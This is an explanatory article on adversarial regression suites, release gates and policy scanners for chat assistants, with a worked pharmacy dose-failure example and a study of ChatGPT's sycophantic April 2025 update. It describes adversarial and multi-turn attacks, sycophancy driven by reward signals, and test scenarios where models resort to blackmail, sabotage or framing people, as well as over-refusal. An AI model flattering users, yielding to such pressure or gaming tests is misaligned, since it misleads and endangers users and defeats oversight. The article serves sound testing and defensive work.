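# Adversarial regression tests and live policy scanning for chat assistants

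## How a chat assistant's failures are tested for, detected and corrected

A chat assistant is a program that answers people in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A company then adds its own instructions, documents and checks. Chat assistants now handle customer service, health questions and general conversation, and all of them sometimes break their developers' rules. For example, an assistant can give dangerous instructions or make up a refund policy.

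Developers have two main tools against such failures. A *regression suite* is a stored set of test cases that the developer reruns after every change to check that old failures have not returned. Many of the cases are *adversarial prompts*, inputs written or selected to make the assistant break its rules. A *policy scanner* is a program, often itself a language model, that checks live user messages or assistant answers against a set of rules and blocks, flags or logs violations. A scanner may catch new failures if a written rule covers them, while a suite tests for failures that are already known. Working out whether using both gets failures fixed sooner takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

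### The parts that can change an answer

The model is one of several parts that shape what a user reads. The operator, the company running the assistant, places standing instructions called the *system prompt* before the user's conversation. Many assistants also search a store of documents and paste what they find into the model's input, so an edit to a help page can change an answer. Tools let the model look up an order or send an email. Filters, including policy scanners, run before or after the model and can replace its answer. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, add stored memories and human operators to the list and note that a fix may be made in almost any of these places.

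A fault can also start in almost any of them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes, none of them to the model. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the assistant does before it answers, and restored it on April 7. From March 26 to April 10 a bug kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for an hour. From April 16 to April 20 a system prompt instruction to keep answers short made the code worse. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem with that instruction. When the engineers later removed system prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. These faults affected quality, not safety, but an instruction to keep answers short could just as easily cut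 a warning out of an answer. That risk is one reason to rerun the suite whenever the model, the prompt or the document store changes, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends.

### Why one pass proves little

Unlike most software, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, because it chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) varied across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of the verdicts changed between runs. Larsen attributes this to small differences in how the hardware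 rounds numbers and to inconsistency in the model that graded the responses. The instability was worst for requests for copyrighted text, where the rules are unclear. The percentages may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial assistants, but a single run is weak evidence for any model that chooses its words partly at random.

If an assistant breaks a rule on a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 20%, a single run passes 80% of the time, ten runs all pass about 11% of the time, and twenty runs about 1%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, applies the same formula to reliability. An assistant that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. A test of an assistant therefore measures a rate, which for adversarial prompts is usually the *attack success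 rate*, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples.

Each test also needs a *grader* to decide whether the response passed. The grader can be a person, a language model with written criteria, or a few lines of code that look for a forbidden phrase. Code is fast and repeatable but can misjudge responses with unexpected wording. Model graders handle varied wording better, but their verdicts are partly random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict from a model grader matched the majority of its own 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time, and it took about 11 votes to reach 95%. Those figures measure only whether a grader agrees with itself. Teams also check model graders against human ones because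 a consistent grader can still be wrong.

A *release gate* is a rule that uses such scores to stop a new version from shipping unless it passes stated tests. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for an internally deployed marketing assistant. Each build answers a bank of questions, which grew from 59 to 133 as the team added awkward cases, and the gate compares five scores with fixed thresholds. A build ships if it meets all five. The gate rejects a build if any score falls below 70% of its threshold, and any other build waits for an engineer. Over 38 runs the gate rejected two builds, both for missing citations. Both would have shipped if the gate had checked only the safety score, which requires a 95% pass rate.

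A threshold on an average is also a poor fit for regression testing. If one old failure returns in a suite of 40 safety cases, the score is still 97.5% and the build passes. Blocking the release when any case fails is too strict, because an acceptable build that passes each of 100 cases 99% of the time will pass all of them on only 37% of attempts. A middle course is to track groups of related cases and treat a drop across a group as the regression. *CASPER* (2026) adopts this approach from earlier work by Ma and colleagues.

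An assistant that refuses everything would get full marks on a test suite made up only of forbidden requests. To detect *over-refusal*, which means declining or blocking a request that the rules allow, a suite must also include harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones. Anthropic's engineers faced a similar problem when they tested web search in their own assistant. They needed both questions that called for a search and questions that did not, because testing only the first kind would have pushed the assistant towards searching for nearly everything.

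Even a careful test suite covers very little of what users will type. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares the hundreds or thousands of queries in a typical test set with the billions that deployed models process each day. If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. Test writers therefore pick hard cases on purpose, but the resulting scores do not describe ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) states this limitation for the company's mental health tests, whose examples it selected because they were likely to go wrong.

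### One failure from start to finish

In an invented example, a large pharmacy chain runs an assistant that holds a million conversations a day. One rule forbids it to suggest a dose above the one on the label and requires it to refer anyone who asks for more to a pharmacist. At nine on a Monday morning, the company ships three changes at once: a newer model, revised help pages and a line in the system prompt asking for shorter answers. About 500 users a day press for a higher dose, often by claiming to be nurses. In one of five such conversations, the assistant now gives a figure without referring the user to a pharmacist. That makes 100 failures a day, or 1 in 10,000 conversations, and the first comes about 15 minutes after the release.

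The suite did hold a case about doses. It ran once before the release and passed, as it would four times in five.

*Detection* comes a week later, after about 700 failures, when a complaint from a customer's daughter reaches the product team. Someone then does *triage*, deciding whether the report is genuine and how serious it is. An engineer replays the conversation 20 times, gets the bad answer four times and marks the incident as urgent. At three that afternoon, with the cause still unknown, the team switches on a filter that withholds answers containing a dose. This is a *mitigation*, a quick measure that limits harm before anyone has repaired the cause. The filter stops nine in ten bad answers, but it also causes a good deal of over-refusal because it withholds the correct label dose from people who need it.

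*Repair* takes longer. The engineers undo the three changes one at a time, find that the line about short answers is responsible, and rewrite it so that the limit does not apply to safety advice. For *verification*, they run the original conversation and several rewordings 300 times in all and see no failures. If the assistant still failed on 1% of such runs, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300, so the remaining rate is probably lower. They also rerun the whole suite and a batch of harmless questions about doses, and on Thursday afternoon they remove the filter.

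The last step is to add the conversation, its rewordings and similar but harmless conversations to the suite as permanent tests, this time with a set number of runs and a pass mark. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a playbook for engineering teams, assigns this job to the team that owned the incident and suggests measuring how long it takes to turn an incident into a permanent test.

### Where the time goes

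*Correction time* is the time from a failure's first appearance in use to a verified, lasting fix. For the pharmacy, it is a little over ten days, divided as follows.

| Stage | What ends it | Length | Failures meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone recognises a possible failure | 7 days | about 700 |
| Mitigation, including triage | A quick measure limits the harm | 6 hours | about 25 |
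| Repair, including verification | A tested fix is in place | 3 days | about 30 |

Other papers divide the sequence differently. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists detecting, triaging, containing, eradicating and recovering. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) counts the first triage as part of detection. Distinguishing between stopping the harm and removing its cause matters more than where the stages are divided, because a company that announces a fix may mean either.

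Nearly all the harm in the example occurs in the first stage, before the team detects the failure. If the team had detected it after one hour, about 4 bad answers would have gone out by then instead of 700, and the total for the incident would have dropped from about 755 to about 59. Even faster detection would then make little difference, because most of the remaining bad answers get past an imperfect filter while engineers work on a repair. Reducing the total further would require a better filter or a faster repair.

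A suite is most useful before any of these stages begins. Twenty runs of the dose case would have had about a 99% chance of exposing the fault before any customer saw it. After a failure reaches users, a suite shortens repair, because engineers can rerun the same cases with each part swapped out in turn and verify a fix in an afternoon. It does little to detect a failure that no case resembles. During the Claude Code episode, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's daily use reproduced the faults at first, and user reports led the engineers to them.

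A scanner can shorten detection, and it can also supply the mitigation if its operator can add a rule quickly, but it doesn't repair the underlying fault. It is hard to judge from ordinary software how much detection can speed up. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents in the systems that run language models at Microsoft and found that automatic monitoring had caught about 74% of them. But these were mostly outages and timeouts, which produce an error code. An answer that recommends twice the correct dose arrives on time and without an error code, so that kind of monitoring records it as a success.

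In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report on running reliable services, Davidovič used simulated incidents to show that mean time to recovery and mean time to mitigation are poor guides to whether a process has improved. A company with four or five incidents a year learns more from the timeline of each incident than from these averages.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose the pharmacy uses a scanner that catches 90% of the bad answers and has a *false positive rate* of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. Each day it flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. The team therefore receives about 1,090 alarms a day, and about 8% of them are real.

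In general, if a share *b* of conversations contain the failure, the scanner catches a share *s* of those, and its false positive rate is *f*, then the share of alarms that are real (the scanner's *precision*) is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

For rare failures, precision depends mostly on how *f* compares with *b*. Here *f* is ten times *b*, so false alarms far outnumber real ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against impersonation and fraud, gives an example with the same ratio and also finds a precision of about 8%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value raises precision to 47%. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would increase the pharmacy's precision by less than one percentage point.

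The rarity in the example is realistic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thinking. Bad replies to these messages must be rarer still. OpenAI compares its detection problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

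The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the pharmacy lets the scanner block answers, it stops 90 dangerous ones a day but also turns away 1,000 customers who did nothing wrong, or 0.1% of its traffic. Most people would probably accept that trade to prevent overdoses, but not to enforce a rule against discussing competitors' prices. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a gentler response, which is to add instructions to the system prompt in the middle of a conversation when a scanner flags possible misuse. The company stops the reply entirely only in a narrow set of cases, so a wrongly flagged user usually gets a more cautious answer instead of none.

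*Logging* doesn't interrupt the customer's conversation, but all 100 bad answers still go out. Once the team knows what to look for, it can search the log to find when the failure began and whom to contact. The log of alarms will still lack the ten failures a day that the scanner missed, which the team can find only through complaints or by checking unflagged conversations.

*Human review* of every alarm, at two minutes each, would take 36 hours of reading a day, or four to five full-time staff, to find 90 real cases. Crume, Cepoi and colleagues warn in *Incident Management Guide*, Google's primer on handling outages, that alerts nobody can act on are noise. A reviewer who finds eleven false alarms for every real one may well start to skim. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) record the same worry about reviewers keeping up in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report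 for the US standards agency NIST. Some practitioners at the agency's workshops were also unsure what to do once they had found an anomaly.

A second, slower check on the flagged conversations can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and passes 5% of the false ones. A reviewer would then see 81 real alarms and 50 false ones each day, so more than 60% would be real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but two language models with similar training probably share some, so the true gain would be smaller. The pharmacy could also scan only the conversations that mention a dose, where failures are far more common. However, harmless conversations that mention a dose are the ones the scanner is most likely to flag by mistake, so its false positive rate would rise.

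Reading the alarms can reveal a new failure sooner than counting them. With the first scanner alone, about 42 false alarms arrive each hour, give or take six or so by chance. The new failure adds fewer than four, too few to notice in the hourly total. Over a full day, the extra 90 alarms stand out from a background of 1,000, though a busy Monday could still hide them. To detect the failure within the hour, someone has to read the alarms as they arrive, or software has to sort them by topic, so that three or four about doses show up where there is normally one.

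## Building a regression suite for an assistant that runs on someone else's model

Many companies rent the model inside their assistant. The assistant sends each conversation to a vendor over an API, a connection that lets one program call another, and the vendor's computers send back the answer. If the pharmacy chain rents its model this way, a change by the vendor can make the assistant start giving wrong doses. The release gate won't run, because the pharmacy itself hasn't released anything.

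Vendors often let customers request a model by a fixed version name, but customers have no easy way to check that the model behind the name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. Once an hour, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and asked for one token, a word or piece of a word, in reply. The test uses the probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely candidates for that token. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, partly because providers process several customers' requests together. The test therefore compares average readings from two periods, then shuffles the readings between the periods many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a gap. Over more than four months, the researchers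 found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host freely downloadable models, so a vendor that serves its own model may change it at a different rate.

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the returned text. It searches for prompts on which the model is about equally likely to give either of two replies, because even a tiny change to the model shifts that balance. Its developers tried it on 131 endpoints. Neither method can measure whether the assistant's medical advice got worse, so the pharmacy needs its own tests for that.

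### Contracts, categories and gates

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that companies manage a rented model like any other outside software they depend on, except that the customer has to write the specification. They cite earlier work in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, although the version name did not change.

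Their scheme starts with a *production contract*, a list of required behaviours with measurable thresholds. For a coding assistant, it might require database code to pass more than 95% of its tests, all JSON output (a strict format that other programs read) to be valid, and no generated code to break a security rule. The regression suite groups its prompts by risk and scores each group separately. A *compatibility gate*, their name for a release gate on model updates, compares each group's score with the contract and sends any breach to a reviewer. The company can then adapt its prompts, change the workflow or switch to a fallback model, and test again. Every run goes into a log with the model's name and the time.

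Separate scores matter because gains in one area can hide losses in another. Suppose the pharmacy has 200 tests, 20 of them about doses. A vendor update fixes ten failures elsewhere but makes six dose tests fail. The overall score rises by two percentage points while the dose score drops from 100% to 70%.

To test the scheme, Chishti and his co-authors gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The prompts covered authentication, data validation and structured output such as JSON. They ran each prompt by hand on Claude's website three to five times. Database and authentication functions stayed stable across models, but structured output varied. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that processed lists of items, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt asked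 for Python. Any of these problems could crash a program that reads the output, even if the code is otherwise competent.

Chishti and colleagues conclude that tests by category reveal regressions that overall correctness scores miss. The paper shows that such regressions occur, but it gives no pass rates, overall or by category, so it doesn't establish how well an overall score would have hidden them. Most of its comparisons are between models with different names, a switch that a customer would normally know about. Only one observation is relevant to silent updates. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a change in the vendor's systems, but chance could explain it equally well, since a model that fails 20% of the time passes five runs in a row 33% of the time. They acknowledge that they set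 their thresholds by intuition and do not know how many runs are enough.

### When to run the suite

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends a *frozen* suite, one whose cases and marking criteria stay the same between runs, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the assistant. The suite combines tests of facts, policy, privacy and bias with past failures. Triggers for a rerun include changes to the model, the prompt, the documents, the vendor or the way the assistant ranks retrieved documents. The team compares the results with the previous baseline, looking for broken rules and ignoring harmless differences in wording.

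The framework also lets developers release a small prompt edit after running only part of the suite. That seems risky because the harmful edit in the Claude Code episode was a single instruction to keep answers short.

A larger gap is that every trigger depends on the company knowing that something has changed, so a silent update by the vendor sets off none of them. The usual remedy is to run the suite on a schedule as well, and the framework suggests periodically rerunning selected tests on the live assistant. With a nightly run, a fault that the suite covers can affect customers for about a day before the suite catches it. The one-letter check could shorten that delay by starting a full run whenever its readings shift.

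### From a complaint to a permanent test

In the pharmacy's case, a customer who said she was a nurse pressed the assistant for a higher dose and got one. Turning her conversation into a test takes more than copying it into a file.

The support team first saves everything that shaped the answer: the full conversation, the system prompt, the retrieved help pages, the model's name and the time. An engineer then tries to reproduce the failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that this requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the random parts of a run, which current test frameworks support poorly. A failure that occurs 2% of the time will be absent from a set of 20 runs about two times in three, so 20 clean runs do not show that the customer was mistaken.

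Next, someone replaces the personal data (names, birth dates and record numbers) with invented data in the same format, and the engineer reruns the conversation to check that it still fails. Details that may have caused the failure, such as the medicine and the claim to be a nurse, have to stay.

The *expected behaviour* comes from the written rule, so the answer should give no figure above the label dose and should refer the user to a pharmacist. Anthropic's guide for engineers suggests checking whether two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on an answer. It also recommends writing a reference answer that passes, to show that the test can be passed and the grader works. If the pharmacists disagree about what the assistant should say, the rule needs to be revised before the test.

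One wording is a poor sample of the ways people might ask, so the team writes *variants*. Some paraphrase the request and others translate it. The verdict should stay the same across all of them, and software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns that a relation can appear to hold in a few runs and fail under repetition. (The same variants can help to train a filter, as in the benchmark RapidResponseBench.)

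Other variants spread the request over several messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested whether three open-weight models keep giving safe answers when a user persists. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one forbidden request, either for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons, and a separate classifier marked every answer as safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first answers were safe. By the sixth answer the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%.

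The study covers only two requests and relies on one automated grader, with no human check. Its conversations also continue after the first unsafe answer, when a real user might have stopped, and an assistant that has given one unsafe answer may be more likely to give another. The figures for later answers therefore do not show how often a new failure appears after 50 answers. Still, the drop by the sixth answer suggests that a suite of single-message tests could badly overestimate an assistant's safety.

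Long conversations are awkward to store as tests. Recorded user messages are easy to repeat, but the later ones may make no sense if the new version replies differently. A model that simulates the user can adapt to those replies, but it adds a second source of randomness. The pharmacy might use recorded messages in its nightly run and a simulated user to search for new failures.

To catch over-refusal, the suite also needs *matched harmless prompts* for each hostile one, such as a nurse's request for the dose on the label or a father's question about what to do after a missed dose.

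The team then sets aside half of the hostile variants as a *held-out* set, which the engineers who write the fix do not see. Ideally, a different person writes the held-out variants than the rest, since one author tends to reuse the same ideas.

*Severity* determines the pass mark. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed assistants, separates failures that can defensibly be priced, such as a mistaken refund, from those that can't, such as a severe clinical error. A company can trade a priced failure against other costs. For an unpriced failure, it sets a maximum probability, and no gain elsewhere can justify exceeding it. A dangerous dose is an unpriced failure. The finished group of tests might look like this:

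| Prompts | Number | Runs in all | The gate blocks the release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint and visible variants | 10 | 300 | a person confirms any failure |
| Held-out variants | 10 | 300 | a person confirms any failure |
| Harmless questions about doses | 20 | 200 | more than 10 get a refusal |

The team also needs a rule for retiring tests. A test that has passed for a year can still catch a returning fault, so it shouldn't be deleted just because it keeps passing. Better reasons are that the policy has changed, the product no longer exists, or another test checks the same behavior. The team should record why it removed a test, because the same complaint may come back.

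### How many runs

If a test fails on a fraction *p* of runs, the number of runs *n* that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. A 20% failure rate needs 14 runs, a 5% rate needs 59 and a 2% rate needs 149. Five runs, the most that the Claude comparison used, would miss a 2% failure rate 90% of the time.

Even if the true failure rate is an acceptable 0.1%, 149 runs will produce at least one failure about 14% of the time. Rerunning the test until it passes would defeat its purpose. The team can decide in advance that one failure leads to a second batch of a fixed size, with its own pass mark.

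Detecting a change in a rate also takes many runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in the pass rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, if the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and miss a real drop 10% of the time. For 50 scenarios that means 5,000 runs, which Bhardwaj estimates would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for agents that carry out complex tasks at $5 to $15 a run. A chat answer usually costs far less. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 trials cost $227, or about 3 cents each, and at that price the 800 runs in the pharmacy's table would cost $24.

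*Sequential testing* reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the pharmacy wants to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 10% one, with the same error limits as before. It starts with a score of 1. Each pass multiplies the score by 0.90/0.99, the chance of a pass at the 10% failure rate divided by the chance at the 1% rate. Each failure multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10. The version fails when the score reaches 18 and passes when it falls to about 0.105. It therefore passes if its first 24 runs all pass, and fails if two of its first 19 runs fail. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method cut the number of runs by 78%. He also adds a third verdict, *inconclusive*, for tests that run out of budget first.

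Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, advises against blocking a change because of a single noisy run and suggests tracking pass rates over large batches. That makes sense for faults a company can tolerate at some rate, but it's less suitable when an assistant gives a dose that could kill someone, because even one confirmed failure of that kind deserves an investigation.

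### When the grader is wrong

With hundreds of runs, even a low grader error rate matters. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of good answers, 149 runs of a faultless assistant have a 78% chance of showing at least one failure. This is why a person must confirm a failure before the pharmacy's gate acts on it. Bad answers that the grader passes are harder to notice because nobody has a reason to open a test that passed, so someone has to read a sample of the passes too.

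Let *a* be the share of good answers that the grader fails and *b* the share of bad answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the grader will report a rate of *r* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, so

*p* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* at 1% and *b* at 10%, a reported rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate of about 2.2%.

To estimate *a* and *b*, pharmacists mark a set of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the team compares their marks with those verdicts. This *calibration* needs a fairly large set, because the grader would have to judge 299 good answers without a mistake before the team could be 95% confident that *a* is below 1%. Bad answers are scarcer, but the team can collect them from old versions of the assistant or produce more by removing the safety instructions in a test environment.

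Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming*, a guide to an open-source testing tool, suggests giving the grader a handful of marked examples with reasons, and says this quickly improves the grading. That may well be true, but measuring an error rate of 1% takes far more examples.

Grading faults can also be much larger than 1%. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a research benchmark. One problem was that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and some ambiguous tasks, and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. The guide recommends reading transcripts regularly and letting a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

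### Comparing two versions

Two versions can have the same pass rate and still behave differently. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple *drift statistic* for consecutive versions *t* and *t* + 1:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces, such as an answer, a refusal or a transfer to a person. In practice, *D* is the share of suite cases whose outcome type changes. If eight of 200 cases go from refusal to answer and eight others go from answer to refusal, the refusal rate stays the same but *D* is 8%. A change may be an improvement, so someone still has to inspect the cases that changed.

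*D* does not measure differences in the content of answers. If the old version gives the label dose and the new one gives twice that amount, both outcomes count as answers and *D* is zero. It would have missed the pharmacy's fault in every conversation where the correct response was an answer, such as the label dose with a referral. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside a separate score for correctness.

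Randomness can also make an unchanged assistant appear to drift. If it refuses a request 90% of the time, two runs of the same version will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The team should first compare a version with itself and count only disagreement above that baseline as drift. Like other suite scores, *D* does not describe ordinary use. OpenAI has compared adversarial prompts with replayed conversations to study a separate question, whether the prompts can predict failure rates in ordinary use.

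### What promptfoo automates

Promptfoo generates adversarial prompts from a description of the assistant's purpose, delivers them in several ways and grades the answers. Its guide *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* shows how to run the tests every night and track the attack success rate in each category. The guide's sample script fails the run if that rate exceeds 15%, which can block a release. Another script fails the run if a company's own tests pass less than 95% of the time. According to the guide, thresholds should depend on the company's tolerance for risk. A 15% threshold would be far too lenient for the dose rule.

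The tool can also retry old failures automatically. According to Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy*, it finds prompts that previously failed against the same assistant, mixes them with new ones and keeps a limited number that it ranks as most relevant. An old failure can therefore drop out of a later run. The tool also searches only the local database, so it misses failures that a colleague found on another machine. A prompt that must run every time belongs in the fixed list of custom tests. People still have to decide what the right answer is and how serious a wrong one would be.

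OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was acquiring promptfoo and would continue the open-source project. It said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust promptfoo's tools. Some customers may now be testing OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own tool. There is no evidence that this has biased any result, but a company that keeps its own test cases and calibration answers can check the tool's verdicts or switch to another tool.

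### Fixing the test and not the fault

The main objection to a regression suite is that it rewards a team for making known prompts pass. The easiest fix for the pharmacy's complaint is to add a line to the system prompt naming the medicine involved. The test would then pass, but a customer who asks about a different medicine could still get a dangerous answer.

Anthropic found something similar when it trained its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied tests in which an assistant could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in generated scenarios resembling the tests reduced bad behaviour on them only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of that data to about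 1%. But training on these test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect.

The researchers got better results by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This training produced the same improvement on the tests with 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model had the best overall result on the audits.

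A company that rents its model usually fixes faults with prompt edits and filters, so the result may not carry over directly. A filter that matches one phrase is probably even narrower than the training Anthropic tried. However, Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on narrow problems, such as one specific attack, and many entries in a suite cover such problems. Telling a narrow fault from a broad one is difficult. For example, the pharmacy's assistant might mishandle only one phrasing, or it might give in to anyone who claims expertise.

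Held-out variants help to show whether a repair fixed the underlying problem or only the response to particular wording. If the repaired assistant passes all ten visible variants but fails three of the ten held-out ones, the engineers have probably fixed little beyond the wording. The check works only while the held-out prompts stay hidden, so once engineers have read one to find out why it failed, it belongs with the visible ones and someone has to write a replacement.

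But held-out paraphrases would probably not have exposed the problem at Anthropic. The test scenarios there were already separate from the training scenarios and only resembled them, yet the scores still improved. The audits differed much more from the training data. The pharmacy therefore also needs fresh tests that apply the same rule to other medicines and other kinds of user. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. Promptfoo suggests running stored tests daily and generating new ones weekly or monthly.

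A fresh set of prompts may be easier or harder than the last one, so its score means little until the team runs the same prompts on the previous version. After a silent vendor update, that version may no longer be available. If it isn't, the team can compare the two versions only on the frozen suite, using the answers it saved from earlier runs.

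## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 and the test that was missing

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had passed the company's formal checks, but by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it because it flattered users heavily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated May 2, explains how the checks missed the fault.

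*Sycophancy* means telling people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, the update did this not only by praising users but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive actions. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that when one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. That answer does little harm, but the same habit is dangerous with a user who wants to stop taking medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

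### How training came to reward flattery

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from general text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last step, the model writes answers to many prompts, several *reward signals* score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

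The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also brought in fresher data and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer earns 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.4 from user feedback, while a flattering one earns 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer wins when

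0.5*w* > 0.3(1 − *w*),

or when *w* is above 0.375. Moving the weight from 0.35 to 0.40 would be enough to turn training from favouring candour to favouring flattery. Several small changes could have the same effect together even if none of them did so alone.

The exact cause is less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The post-mortem does not list that message among the causes or report an experiment that removed one change at a time, like the one Anthropic's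 engineers ran on their system prompt.

### What each check measured

OpenAI's *offline evaluations* use stored prompts to test a new model's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The update's results looked good, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the assistant, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

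Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec already had an entire section against sycophancy. Testing for it was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A simple version could present the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. As with tests for over-refusal, it would need good plans as well as bad ones.

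*Safety evaluations* could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause, along with answers about suicide and health. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (stating false information as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. A sycophantic model can do harm without an attacker, so its attack success rate could have stayed the same even if it harmed users.

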